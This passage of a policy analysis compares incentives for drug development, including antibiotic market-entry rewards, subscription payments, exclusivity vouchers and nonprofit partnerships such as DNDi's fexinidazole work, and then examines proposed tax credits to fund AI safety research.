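The companies that would receive the reward gain from a high estimate of its size, and they are also the main source of information about what it needs to cover. For the 2014 study, Sertkaya and colleagues took several cost figures from interviews with drug companies and industry experts. Outterson worked with an internal financial model from Pfizer, although he made the modeling decisions himself, published the full spreadsheet and took no outside funding. Better information may not have been available.

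A modest exaggeration has a large effect because the formula divides the cost by two small numbers. For the first company in the worked example, every extra dollar of claimed cost adds almost $15 to the reward. Claiming it would spend $350 million instead of $300 million would raise the reward by about $740 million, and claiming a 12 percent chance of success instead of 15 percent would raise it by $1.1 billion. A regulator would struggle to disprove either claim, since nobody knows the true chance of success for a new kind of antibiotic.

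Governments can also overpay even when every company is honest. Suppose three companies could each develop a useful antibiotic, and they need rewards of $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion. A regulator that can't tell them apart has to offer all three the same amount. An offer of $1 billion brings one drug, $2 billion brings two for a total of $4 billion, and $3 billion brings three for $9 billion. The third drug adds $5 billion to the bill, although its developer needed only $3 billion. Årdal and colleagues chose $1 billion partly because a reward large enough to bring every possible antibiotic to market would have raised total spending sharply.

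In the Statecraft interview, Christopher Snyder suggests ways to check companies' claims about their costs. A funder can look at the cost of similar products or consult former industry officials, though it may not know whether they are still loyal to the industry. It can also delay choosing a disease and have companies working on different diseases compete for the money. A company that exaggerates its costs then risks losing the whole program to another disease. Governments that have already committed to antibiotics could still do this by having companies working on different kinds of infection compete.

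Another option is to base the reward on what the drug is worth to patients. Woods notes in *Antimicrobial drug pricing* that experts disagree about whether payments should cover research costs or reflect value. With a reward based on value, the regulator doesn't need to know companies' costs, and companies won't pursue a drug that costs more to develop than it is worth. But the value of a new antibiotic is even more uncertain than its cost. The 2014 study by Sertkaya and colleagues estimates the value of one for hospital pneumonia at between $1.1 billion and $161 billion, a range that could justify almost any of the rewards discussed here.

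Snyder argues that when a product is worth far more than it costs, paying slightly too much is a smaller mistake than going without it. That is a good reason not to bargain over the last few million dollars, but it is less persuasive when the right payment is uncertain by billions, which a health service could spend on existing treatments.

### England's subscription payments

England based its payments on the drugs' value, so it did not have to work out research costs. In a pilot that began in 2022, the National Health Service (NHS) paid a fixed yearly fee for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much doctors used. The Japanese company Shionogi supplied cefiderocol, and Pfizer supplied ceftazidime-avibactam. The fee was £10 million a year for each drug, as National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement* reports.

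The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on whether treatments are worth their price, helped assess each drug's value to the health service. Woods, who worked on those assessments, explains that a fixed fee gives the company a steadier income while doctors hold the drug in reserve. It also gives the company no reason to encourage doctors to prescribe more.

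NHS England calls the pilot a success. It showed that a health service could value an antibiotic, agree on a fee and pay it regardless of how many doses were used. It could not show whether such fees lead to new drugs, because both companies had already developed theirs. To qualify for the Pfizer contract, a drug had to have reached the UK market between 2017 and 2019, according to NHS England's *Provision of an Existing Antimicrobial to the NHS in England*. The two contracts therefore did not bring about either drug, but they may have helped research by showing investors that a government would pay.

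The current scheme covers the whole United Kingdom and uses a simpler valuation. Assessors score each drug and place it in one of four value bands, according to NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*. Drugs that score too low don't get a subscription. The criteria in *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* include how well the drug works compared with current treatment, whether patients have other options, whether the drug acts in a new way, and how easy it is to give and monitor. The company must also meet conditions on responsible use, reliable supply and pollution from its factories.

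The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* puts the subscription fees for each drug at £5 million to £20 million a year, within a yearly budget of £100 million. That budget would pay for five drugs at the highest fee or 20 at the lowest. At $1.30 to the pound, the highest fee is about $26 million a year, or around 8 percent of the $310 million a year that Outterson thinks a developer needs worldwide. The lowest fee is about 2 percent of that amount.

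NHS England invited bids for the new scheme in August 2024, and the contracts were due to begin on April 1, 2026. But in June 2026 a health minister told Parliament that a panel was still assessing the drugs (Hodgson, 2026, *Antimicrobials*). Under NHS England's tender notice, a contract initially runs for three years, or less if the drug's exclusivity ends sooner, with options to extend it.

Sweden instead guarantees a company a minimum yearly income from an antibiotic. Hospitals pay for what they use, and the state makes up any shortfall. Outterson (2020) points out that Sweden designed this mainly to keep existing antibiotics on its market. That is a reasonable aim for a small country, since companies may not register a drug where they expect to sell very little of it. But a payment can be large enough to keep an existing drug available in Sweden without covering any of the cost of developing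 it.

### The PASTEUR bill

The United States could make a much larger difference than England because the sums proposed in Congress are much larger. The Pioneering Antimicrobial Subscriptions to End Upsurging Resistance (PASTEUR) Act would give each qualifying drug a subscription contract worth $750 million to $3 billion. Congress has yet to pass it, and *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives*, published in September 2026, lists no subscription scheme among the US incentives in force.

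A contract at the top of the range, $3 billion, would by itself provide nearly all of Outterson's $3.1 billion, and one at the bottom, $750 million, about a quarter. Outterson considers the amounts in the bill large enough to work, as long as other wealthy countries pay their share. A company starting laboratory work would also want to know which drugs would get the larger amount and which the smaller. With a total reward of $750 million, the first company in the worked example would fall far short of breaking even.

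The delay itself makes the bill worth less to companies. If the first company thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the reward will exist when its drug is ready, Congress would have to double the amount it promises, from $4.2 billion to $8.5 billion. The second company, which would need about $930 million, has the same problem, but it only has to guess what Congress will do in the next five years, which is easier. This uncertainty gives companies another reason to concentrate on drugs they have nearly finished.

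A legally binding commitment would help more than a budget that politicians can cut each year. CGD has proposed a permanent institution to hold the money for such rewards and confirm that companies have earned them. It says governments have made so few of these commitments because they are expensive, slow to design and hard to administer.

### Exclusivity that can be sold to another company

The European Commission proposed a reward that would need no public budget. Under its plan to revise EU drug law, the developer of an important new antibiotic would receive a transferable exclusivity voucher, which would keep cheaper copies of a different drug off the market for longer. The developer could sell the voucher to the maker of a best-selling drug. A US priority review voucher, by contrast, only speeds up a regulator's decision.

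The cost falls on whoever buys the other medicine. Suppose a voucher adds one year of exclusivity, and a company uses it for a drug on which European health systems spend €1 billion a year. If generic copies would have cost a fifth as much, the delay costs those health systems €800 million. The company might make €700 million in additional profit from the year, but if the next-highest bidder would gain only €400 million, the voucher will sell for a little over €400 million. Health systems then pay an extra €800 million, the antibiotic's developer receives about half that amount, and the company that bought the voucher gains almost €300 million without doing any research in return.

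Issuing more exclusivity vouchers would lower the price of each, as with priority review vouchers, but each voucher would still delay generic copies of a drug. The reward would also depend on which best-selling drugs were losing their protection that year, rather than on the antibiotic's value.

*Challenges and opportunities for incentivising antibiotic research and development in Europe* reports that fourteen member states suggested subscriptions, market entry rewards or payments for reaching particular stages of development instead. These would show up in government budgets, which makes them harder to pass but easier to control, because a government that wants a developer to have €400 million can pay it that amount directly.

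Vouchers do have one advantage in Europe. If a voucher applied throughout the EU, every country that used the best-selling drug would contribute, including countries that would never agree to pay for a subscription.

### Whether companies have invested more

There is little evidence that any of these rewards has increased investment in antibiotics. *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* compares the rules of the 20 incentives it found in force in eight jurisdictions, but does not measure their effect on research. It concludes that the older schemes, which were not specific to antibiotics, did little to improve the business case for developing them. The US bill has not passed, so it can have affected investment only through companies' hopes that it will.

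The English payments are too small and too recent to be a fair test of whether subscriptions encourage antibiotic development. A company that began laboratory work when the pilot contracts started in 2022 would still be years from approval. The number of antibacterial products in clinical trials fell between 2023 and 2025, but most of those projects began before the pilot, so the decline is weak evidence for or against subscriptions.

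Expected rewards seem to have affected which drugs investors look for. The AMR Action Fund invests in antibiotics in phase 2 and phase 3 trials. In its 2021 call for proposals, the fund said it expected suitable drugs to have a good chance of meeting the likely requirements of the English pilot and the PASTEUR bill. This is evidence that investors were paying attention to the two schemes, but the fund might have put the same money into other antibiotics without them.

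In 2018, Årdal and colleagues forecast that two innovative antibiotics could earn rewards within five years. The forecast relied on companies expecting governments to create the rewards, since promising drugs would probably not reach the market otherwise. If that is right, the years of debate about rewards may have kept companies working on some drugs they would have dropped. The debate may also have misled investors who counted on money that has not arrived.

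The best way to test whether a large reward is enough would be to count new projects after it becomes law and compare them with new projects on infections that don't qualify, as Kong and Zhao did for the GAIN Act. Counting approvals would take far longer, and most of the drugs counted would already have been in trials when the law passed.

### Leaving other countries to pay

A new antibiotic can save lives in countries that paid nothing towards it, so each government has a reason to let others fund the reward. Suppose ten countries would each gain $1 billion from a drug that needs a reward of $3.1 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $310 million and is $690 million better off. If one country refuses and the other nine cover the full reward, it saves $310 million and can still buy the drug. If several refuse, the reward is too small and nobody gets the drug, even though it would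 have been worth about three times its cost.

This makes the English payments hard to judge on their own. Outterson and the infectious disease specialist John Rex calculated that the reward would be up to $4 billion if the whole G20 paid on the same scale as the English pilot. By that standard England was paying a fair share. But *Overcoming challenges in the economic evaluation of interventions to optimise antibiotic use* notes that very few countries apart from the UK and Sweden have separated payment from sales volume. Companies therefore can't count on the full reward to pay for trials.

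Årdal and colleagues suggested that Europe should pay at least a third of any global reward, starting with a small group of willing countries. They thought governments where resistance is worst would do better to spend the money on controlling infections and preventing the misuse of existing drugs than to contribute to the reward. That is sensible for public health, but the other countries would have to pay more.

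A country that refuses to contribute runs some risk of not getting the drug. A subscription contract can oblige the company to supply it, while in a country without a contract, nobody may sell it. Cipla, for example, withdrew the application for European approval of plazomicin after buying the drug from Achaogen. That risk gives governments a selfish reason to pay something, but only enough to make it worthwhile for a company to register and supply the drug. Paying for the research still depends on governments cooperating, or on one country as large as the United States deciding that the drug is worth the whole cost.

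The same problem exists within each country's health system. In slides for a US government advisory council, Outterson (2021) observes that money spent on cancer treatments doesn't fund antibiotic research. Chemotherapy leaves patients vulnerable to infection, so a company that sells an expensive cancer drug benefits from effective antibiotics but contributes nothing to developing them. Transferable exclusivity vouchers would collect money from the buyers of such drugs, but not from the companies that make them.

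## Nonprofit partnerships that develop drugs for neglected diseases

Donors can also pay a nonprofit to develop a drug, so that the research does not depend on a company expecting a profit. These nonprofits, called product development partnerships, manage drug development with public and charitable money and contract the work out to companies and universities. Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) began in 1999, the TB Alliance in 2000 and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) in 2003. DNDi's founders include the aid organization Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the Institut Pasteur and medical research institutes in India and Kenya.

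Nonprofit partnerships are a form of push funding. Unlike a tax credit, which covers only part of the cost of developing a drug, a partnership can cover nearly all of it, so it can develop drugs that will never bring in revenue.

### How a partnership runs a project

A partnership starts with a target product profile, a written description of the drug that patients need. Companies write these profiles too, but usually with paying customers in mind. A partnership's profile might specify a pill that can be stored without refrigeration and is safe for children. Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), for example, worked with Novartis on a form of the malaria drug Coartem that dissolves in water, for children too young to swallow tablets.

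The partnership then looks for compounds that might fit the profile. At DNDi, an independent scientific committee makes recommendations to the board. DNDi has no laboratories or factories, a model of research that DNDi (2019) calls "virtual". DNDi pays some contractors only for reaching agreed milestones, and advances money to other partners against reports of what they spend.

The partnership also has to stop projects that are failing. DNDi tested its sleeping sickness drug fexinidazole against Chagas disease, which needs much longer treatment, and some patients showed signs of liver damage. By 2025 DNDi was spending less than €3,000 a year on that project, compared with €1.3 million on finding better ways to use an existing Chagas drug.

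Finally, the partnership negotiates supply and price before the drug reaches the market, while the company still needs the partnership's money and trial data. Without such an agreement, a drug can run short even if public money helped develop it, as happened with miltefosine.

### Fexinidazole, from a company's shelf to patients

Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, is almost always fatal without treatment. For decades the main drug for its late stage was an arsenic compound that killed up to 5 percent of patients. A safer drug, eflornithine, required 56 infusions over two weeks.

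DNDi first improved on this by combining existing drugs. *Product Development Partnerships*, a review of work on the disease, describes how DNDi built on earlier research by MSF and the World Health Organization (WHO). The resulting treatment, NECT, combines eflornithine with a Chagas drug and needs only 14 infusions. But patients still had to go to a hospital and have a spinal tap to show how far the disease had progressed.

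Another partnership had already tried to develop a pill, DB289. It first tested the drug in patients in 2001, but the project failed in 2008 because the drug damaged the kidneys. *Fexinidazole for Human African Trypanosomiasis, the Fruit of a Successful Public-Private Partnership* (Bernhard, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) credits the project with preparing the way for later trials.

In 2005 DNDi began searching the nitroimidazoles, an old class of compounds. It collected more than 800 of these and related molecules from companies, universities and retired chemists. The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute found that 80 killed the parasite in the laboratory, and 35 did so at doses far below those that harmed mammalian cells. Eight cured mice with the early stage of the disease, and four cured the late stage. DNDi chose fexinidazole from those four.

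The German company Hoechst had made fexinidazole in the 1970s and dropped it in the 1980s after a change of strategy. *Innovative Partnerships for the Elimination of Human African Trypanosomiasis* reports that one of the scientists who picked it for DNDi had studied it at Hoechst as a student. Companies had also lost interest in nitroimidazoles, the class that includes fexinidazole, because the whole class fails a standard test for genetic damage. The bacteria used in the test have an enzyme, absent in animals, that activates these compounds. Fexinidazole passed when researchers used bacteria without the enzyme.

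Sanofi, which had absorbed Hoechst, joined the project in 2009. DNDi ran the trials, and Sanofi took on manufacturing, registration and distribution. The main trial began in 2012 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and the Central African Republic and randomly assigned 394 late-stage patients to fexinidazole or NECT. After 18 months, treatment had succeeded in 91.2 percent of the fexinidazole group and 97.6 percent of the NECT group, according to *2018 in review*. WHO considered the difference acceptable.

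The pill was therefore somewhat less effective per patient treated. But on these figures it would cure more people overall if it reached at least 7 percent more patients than NECT, which seems likely when treatment no longer requires a hospital bed. In 2019 WHO made fexinidazole the first choice except in severe late-stage disease, where it still prefers NECT.

The trials were hard to run. Teams screened more than two million people to enroll 749 patients, including those in two smaller studies. They installed solar panels and satellite dishes at remote hospitals and made 570 visits to check the work.

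DNDi spent €55 million on fexinidazole between 2005 and 2018, and Sanofi estimated its contribution at €13 million. DNDi's donors included several European governments, the Gates Foundation and MSF. In November 2018 the European Medicines Agency gave fexinidazole a favorable opinion under a procedure that holds drugs not intended for sale in Europe to the same criteria as European medicines. The DRC approved the drug the next month, and the first patient outside a trial received it in March 2020. Sanofi donates it to WHO, so patients pay nothing.

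Fexinidazole is unusually good evidence that a subsidy can lead to drug development that wouldn't have happened otherwise, because its history shows what happened without one. Researchers reported in 1983 that it could cure most infected mice, but the company that owned it didn't develop it, and nobody else did for more than 20 years. By then the original patents had expired.

DNDi and Sanofi earned a priority review voucher when the FDA approved the drug in 2021, and Fierce Pharma reports that they agreed to share it equally. DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) values its share at €39 million, or about 70 percent of what it had spent. DNDi received the last €28 million of that in February 2025.

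DNDi began its search two years before Congress created the voucher program, so the voucher can't have prompted the project. But it may have encouraged Sanofi to join, and it gave both partners a reason to seek US approval for a drug that African patients were already taking. If Sanofi's half of the voucher was worth as much as DNDi's, the company received about three times what it estimated it had spent by 2018, though it also pays for donating the drug.

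Screening, tsetse fly control and treatments older than fexinidazole deserve most of the credit for controlling sleeping sickness. Reported cases in Africa fell from nearly 40,000 in 1998 to fewer than 10,000 in 2009, more than a decade before fexinidazole came into use.

### Acoziborole and the last few hundred cases

DNDi and Sanofi have since developed acoziborole, a sleeping sickness treatment that patients take as a single dose of three pills. A European Medicines Agency committee endorsed it in February 2026 for patients aged 12 and over who weigh at least 40 kilograms. AP's *New sleeping sickness pill gets nod* (2026) reports that more than 95 percent of about 200 patients in the main trial were considered cured after 18 months.

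The trial had no comparison group, which is less of a problem for a disease that is almost always fatal without treatment. But 200 patients are too few to reveal a rare side effect, which matters more if health workers start giving the pill to people without waiting for a full diagnosis.

NPR's *A new drug could be the beginning of the end* (2026) reported in March that acoziborole could be in use by early 2027. In November, 150 health workers from two DRC provinces finished training to introduce it, according to allAfrica's *150 prestataires de santé formés au déploiement d'un nouveau traitement* (2026). Sanofi will donate this drug too, and researchers are studying it in children as young as one.

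Acoziborole may also work against the rarer East African form of the disease. In *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*, Kaiser (2026) found that the drug killed that form's parasite in the laboratory and expects it to work in patients too, but no trial has yet shown this.

A company could hardly make money from such a drug. Countries reported fewer than 600 cases of the main form of sleeping sickness in 2024. To recover €55 million from 600 patients a year over ten years, a company would have to charge each patient about €9,200, before paying for manufacturing or failed projects. Sales would also soon end if the drug eliminated the disease, as its developers hope.

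### What a new drug costs DNDi

DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs* reports direct spending of €4 million to €60 million per project up to registration, based on eight projects. After adding an average allowance for failures, DNDi estimates that it can develop a treatment from existing drugs for €4 million to €32 million and a new chemical entity for €60 million to €190 million. A common industry estimate for a new drug is $2.6 billion, but it doesn't measure the same thing as DNDi's figures.

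| | DNDi's estimate for a new chemical entity | Industry estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €60m–€190m | $2.6bn |
| Failed projects | Included, using average failure rates | Included |
| Return investors could have earned elsewhere | Left out | Included |
| Work and compounds donated by companies | Left out | Companies pay for their own |
| Diseases | A few, mainly infections | Many |

Donations from companies explain little of the gap if DNDi's accounting is roughly right. DNDi recorded company contributions equal to 12.5 percent of its spending on average, and adding that share would raise €190 million to only about €214 million. But this leaves out research done before the project began, such as the synthesis of fexinidazole by Hoechst's chemists and the early animal tests, which DNDi didn't have to pay for.

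The return on capital matters much more. Suppose DNDi spent its €55 million on fexinidazole evenly over 13 years. An investor who provided that money and wanted 11 percent a year would need about €111 million by the end to break even. DNDi's donors don't ask for a return, but they could have used the money for something else in the meantime, so the delay still has a cost.

*Keeping the Promise* (2023), a report that promotes the partnerships, uses an industry figure of €1.2 billion that excludes the return on capital. This makes the comparison with DNDi fairer, and the figure is still more than six times DNDi's highest estimate.

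Part of the remaining difference comes from the drugs themselves. A heart drug may need trials in thousands of patients to show a small benefit over existing treatment, whereas fexinidazole needed 749 patients. DNDi also often starts with compounds that somebody has already studied. Its allowance for failures depends on assumed failure rates, since eight projects are too few to establish how often its drugs fail. Vieira (2020) points out that industry studies also differ in what they count and often rely on confidential data.

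DNDi's figures show that a nonprofit can develop some new drugs for far less than a billion euros, but not that it could develop a cancer drug at that price or that a company would have spent a billion on fexinidazole. DNDi's estimates have also risen. Its *An Innovative Approach to R&D for neglected patients* (2014) put the cost of developing a new chemical entity at €30 million to €40 million before counting failed projects, and fexinidazole cost more.

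### Funding and results

DNDi delivered six treatments in its first ten years on a budget of about €182.5 million, according to DNDi (2013). It now counts 17 treatments. Its accounts imply that it had used about €890 million by the end of 2025, or roughly €52 million per treatment, including failures, administration and drugs still in development. But the treatments vary a great deal. Fexinidazole was DNDi's first new chemical entity, so the earlier treatments all combined or adapted existing drugs.

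Partnerships depend on a much larger system of research funding. The world spent $4.17 billion on research into neglected diseases in 2023, according to the G-FINDER survey results in Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). That was almost unchanged from 2022 but nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) reports that tuberculosis research received $806 million, about a sixth of governments' target of $5 billion a year.

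The TB Alliance also cites an estimate by Impact Global Health that such research returns more than $400 for every dollar spent. Even if the estimate is right, it is an average for the whole field, including work by companies and universities, so it can't be used to predict what another dollar for a partnership would achieve.

Much of the evidence on the partnerships comes from people involved in them. Bernhard and her co-authors, for example, work at the institute that tested DNDi's compounds and monitored the fexinidazole trials. Their account is detailed and acknowledges difficulties, but one success can't show how often partnerships choose good projects. An independent evaluation would have to follow every project the partnerships started and compare the results with those of companies that received similar grants.

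### Combining grants with market rewards

Some partnerships develop a drug with grants and rely on a market reward for part of the return. The TB Alliance acquired the rights to pretomanid from Chiron in 2002 and developed it with donors' money. The FDA approved it in August 2019 for use with two other drugs against highly resistant tuberculosis. In the main trial, which had 109 patients in South Africa, the six-month treatment worked in about nine out of ten. Older treatments for such patients took 18 months or longer and often failed.

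The approval earned the TB Alliance a priority review voucher. The organization also licensed Mylan to sell pretomanid, at an initial price of $364 per course in poorer countries. As with fexinidazole, work on the drug began before vouchers existed. A voucher can help a nonprofit pay for its next drug, but donors still have to fund the trials needed to earn the voucher, without knowing how much it will sell for.

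Zoliflodacin, an antibiotic for gonorrhea, relies on both public funding and ordinary sales in richer countries. AstraZeneca scientists discovered it, and the company Innoviva now owns it. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), which DNDi and WHO set up in 2016, led the final trial, which enrolled 930 people. A single oral dose cured about 91 percent of infections, compared with 96 percent for the standard injection and pill, and the trial met its target for non-inferiority. The FDA approved zoliflodacin in December 2025.

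GARDP has the rights to zoliflodacin in most low- and middle-income countries, and Innoviva has them in the main commercial markets. The drug qualifies for ten years of exclusivity under the GAIN Act. The partnership avoids part of the problem that ruined Achaogen, because Innoviva doesn't have to recover the full cost of the final trial from sales, but it still has to earn enough from them to keep the drug on the market.

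The arrangement again raises the question of additionality. If Innoviva would have run the trial without help, donors saved it money on a drug it could sell in rich countries. Their funding would still have been useful, because the company might not have registered the drug in poorer countries on its own.

### Dependence on a few donors

The United Kingdom (€205 million), the Gates Foundation (€142 million) and MSF (€99 million) account for nearly half of the €921 million that DNDi has received or been promised since 2003. Philanthropic funding for the field as a whole is even more concentrated. Impact Global Health found that the Gates Foundation provided 83 percent of it in 2023.

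DNDi's accounts show how quickly the money can fall.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from governments and international bodies | €40.6m | €31.0m |
| Total income | €57.1m | €48.5m |
| Total spending | €65.7m | €52.9m |
| Spending on sleeping sickness | €8.4m | €5.3m |
| Spending on leishmaniasis | €10.7m | €7.3m |

Spending fell by 19 percent in a year. Part of the drop was probably due to trials ending, since DNDi's work on acoziborole was nearly complete. But donors were also withdrawing. In 2025 the Gates Foundation cut one grant for research on parasitic worms from $8.2 million to $2 million, and DNDi had no US government money left to spend after that year. The United Kingdom gave €9.4 million in 2025 and had committed only €11.4 million for all later years.

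DNDi's financial report, which its board approved in June 2026, lists "donor exit" among the organization's main risks. According to the report, donors have shifted towards health security and technology and place less emphasis on partnerships and neglected diseases. *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* (Patton, 2025), an article produced in partnership with others in the field, describes DNDi's search for new funders, including governments in the global south and investors who accept lower returns.

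Partnerships are especially vulnerable to sudden funding cuts because drug development takes so long. Fexinidazole took 13 years from the first search to a favorable regulatory opinion, while many grants last three to five years. If a donor leaves halfway through a trial, the partnership may have to drop a promising drug or take money from another project. A partnership that plans to give the drug away can't raise money by selling shares in its future profits, as a company sometimes can.

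Voucher income has given DNDi some protection. DNDi put €34 million of that income into a reserve in 2022, according to its *2022 Financial Report*, and drew €3.5 million from the reserve in 2025 to help cover its deficit. But it can't count on earning another voucher when donors leave.

### Choosing projects and finding compounds

A partnership's staff and scientific advisers don't lose money if a drug fails, unlike a company that risks its own, and they may want to protect a project they have worked on for years. Donors can't easily tell whether a project continues because it is promising or because nobody wants to end it.

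Donors can make this worse by restricting what their money may pay for. If a grant covers only one drug, a partnership that stops work on that drug may lose the grant. It can move unrestricted money to a better project. DNDi reported that its unrestricted core funding fell from 50 percent in 2021 to 30 percent in 2022. But donors who give unrestricted money must trust the partnership's judgment, and a government may find that hard to defend to its taxpayers.

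Committees can also set their requirements too high. Fexinidazole was good enough on every measure, but Bernhard et al. point out that it was not the most potent, least toxic or best absorbed compound in its class. A committee looking for an outstanding drug might have rejected it.

Partnerships also rely on companies for many of their compounds. Fexinidazole came from Hoechst, pretomanid from Chiron and zoliflodacin from AstraZeneca. A company can refuse to share a compound or insist on keeping the rights to the most profitable markets. DNDi may never learn about a useful compound if the people who worked on it retired without publishing their results.

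Companies made many of these compounds while looking for drugs they could sell. If companies stop working on infectious diseases, partnerships will have fewer shelved drugs to revive and will have to pay for more of the early research. DNDi already pays for some, spending about €6 million on early research in 2025, but €1.7 million of that came from a US government grant that has no money left for later years.

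## Proposals to pay for AI safety research on the drug model

Proposals to subsidize AI safety research borrow from most of the drug schemes. Some would give AI companies a tax credit, some would pay for results, and others would fund researchers outside the companies. Few of these are in operation, and some omit details that determine how much a company would receive and what it would have to do in return.

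### A tax credit for safety research

In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel mainly propose a tax credit for AI safety research. They want to make this research more profitable without penalizing work on more powerful systems. A company that spent $40 million on safety research would receive $10 million at 25 percent, the current rate of the orphan drug credit, or $20 million at that credit's original rate of 50 percent.

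According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, the credit would cover staff training in secure design, testing against hostile users, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It would also cover interpretability, the study of how a system reaches its decisions. The draft proposes starting with broad categories whose costs an auditor can verify and refining them as the field matures. It also suggests letting companies deduct the cost of safety investments sooner.

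A drug company must get an orphan designation from the FDA before claiming the orphan credit. For AI safety research, Arbel says the article relies on attestation (formally vouching for a claim) and audit. According to a summary of the 2025 draft on Arbel's website, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would use its experience with ordinary research claims, require detailed safety documentation and refer to industry benchmarks. The IRS can check how many hours a team worked, but it would need outside experts to judge whether the work was about safety.

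### A credit for buyers of certified systems

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also give a tax credit to customers who choose AI systems with a safety certificate, similar to the tax break for energy-efficient appliances. Arbel gives the example of a 10 percent credit on each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies usually charge.

Suppose a business pays $1 million a year for AI services and gets 10% back, or $100,000, if the system is certified. A certified developer could raise its price to about $1.11 million and still match an uncertified rival that charges $1 million. This would bring in up to $56 million more a year on $500 million of eligible sales, although competition between certified developers would pass some of the benefit to customers. A developer with $100 million of eligible sales could gain only about $11 million. If earning the certificate cost each company $40 million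 a year, only the larger one would find it worthwhile.

The buyer's credit is a pull incentive because a developer benefits only if its system passes. Like pediatric exclusivity, it would pay the most to companies with the largest sales. But it could also influence foreign developers, who want American customers even though they pay little or no US tax.

Arbel suggests that the certificate cover properties that customers may not pay enough for. These include resistance to hostile inputs, safeguards against misuse, and some assurance that a system isn't behaving well only because it is being tested. Researchers don't yet have reliable tests for all of these, so he would begin with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. Frequent updates would keep the certificate from falling behind the technology, but a company planning a three-year research project wouldn't know which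 requirements its system would have to meet at the end.

### Taking the money back after a failure

The 2025 draft had four parts, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025): the two credits, escalating tax penalties for companies that did not meet safety standards, and public safety research funded by those penalties. The abstract of the 2026 article lists three parts. It keeps the two credits and the public safety work, but would fund that work with money recaptured from unsafe developers who had received tax benefits. It does not mention separate penalties.

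Narotzki explains that the draft would have imposed a tax surcharge on a company that deployed a system causing foreseeable harm, for example to critical infrastructure. The government would also have taken back earlier tax benefits after a significant safety failure. A company that had claimed $10 million a year in benefits for five years could have had to repay $50 million.

Unlike a surcharge, which can apply to any developer, recapture applies only to developers that have received a tax benefit. If the government could take back only the safety credit, a company that had done a lot of safety research might have to repay a large sum after a failure, while one that had never claimed the credit would repay nothing. Congress could avoid this by also taking back the ordinary research credit, which many technology companies claim.

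Recapture would also be an unsteady source of money for public research. It would bring in nothing in years without a serious failure, so a laboratory couldn't rely on it to hire staff.

### The 25 percent credit

In March 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a more specific plan, *AI Security Tax Incentive*. It proposes a 25 percent tax credit that would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission on what should qualify.

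Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, explains the plan for the group and lists eight areas of research that would count:

- security against attacks and unauthorized access
- alignment with human values
- transparency, including interpretability
- governance, such as oversight and risk management
- data privacy
- robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- fairness to different users
- collaboration between people and AI systems

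The list covers much more than research on keeping powerful AI systems under control. A company that spent $35 million on data privacy and $5 million on alignment would get the same credit as one that did the reverse. Customers already have reason to pay for privacy and security, so companies might do much of that work without a subsidy.

To receive the credit, a company would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before, a condition called maintenance of effort. It would also have to publish its findings, though it could withhold details that would create a security risk. Publication would let other companies use the results and let outsiders judge whether the research was worth paying for. But it would also give the company's rivals free use of its research, so the credit would have to be large enough to make up for that.

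Finally, the company must maintain a public safety framework that explains how it will test its systems for dangerous abilities, what it will do if it finds them, and how it will respond to incidents. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks. They might therefore need to make only some additions to cover the required elements, which include human oversight and fair treatment of users.

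### Ten million dollars or two

Haykel illustrates the credit with an imaginary developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25 percent credit would be $10 million. But he describes the $10 million as the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, and exempting $10 million from tax would be worth much less than a $10 million credit.

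A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes, while an exemption reduces only its taxable income. At the US corporate rate of 21 percent, exempting $10 million of income saves $2.1 million.

| | Tax on $1bn of income | Saving | Saving as a share of the $40m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | $210m | – | – |
| $10m tax credit | $200m | $10m | 25% |
| $10m of income exempt from tax | $207.9m | $2.1m | 5.25% |

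ARI's original memo describes a 25 percent credit and doesn't mention exempt income, so ARI probably intended the $10 million. A bill would have to make this clear, because a subsidy of about 5 percent would be much less likely to change what a company does.

*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests a tax credit or deduction for safety spending. If Matrix could deduct its $40 million a second time, it would save $8.4 million.

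Like the orphan drug credit, a safety credit or deduction would do little at first for a company with no taxable profit. Haykel suggests the government could pay such a company the credit in cash or let it sell the credit to a company that owes tax.

### Whether to pay for all spending or only for growth

The maintenance of effort rule is meant to ensure that the credit supports research companies would not have funded anyway. Haykel's example applies the 25 percent to all of Matrix's qualifying spending. On that reading, a company that spends more than it did the previous year can claim the credit on its full qualifying spending. The government could instead pay the credit only on the increase.

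Suppose Matrix spent $39 million the year before. Its $40 million would earn $10 million under the first rule, although it had increased its spending by only $1 million. Under the second rule it would earn $250,000.

| Spending this year, after $39m last year | Credit on all spending | Credit on growth alone |
|---|---|---|
| $38m | 0 | 0 |
| $39m | 0 | 0 |
| $40m | $10m | $0.25m |
| $60m | $15m | $5.25m |

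The first rule gives Matrix a very strong reason to spend slightly more than it did last year. If it had planned to cut its spending to $32 million, spending another $8 million would bring it to $40 million and earn it $10 million. Beyond that point, it would get 25 cents for each extra dollar. But if Matrix was going to spend $40 million anyway, the government would pay it $10 million without increasing its spending.

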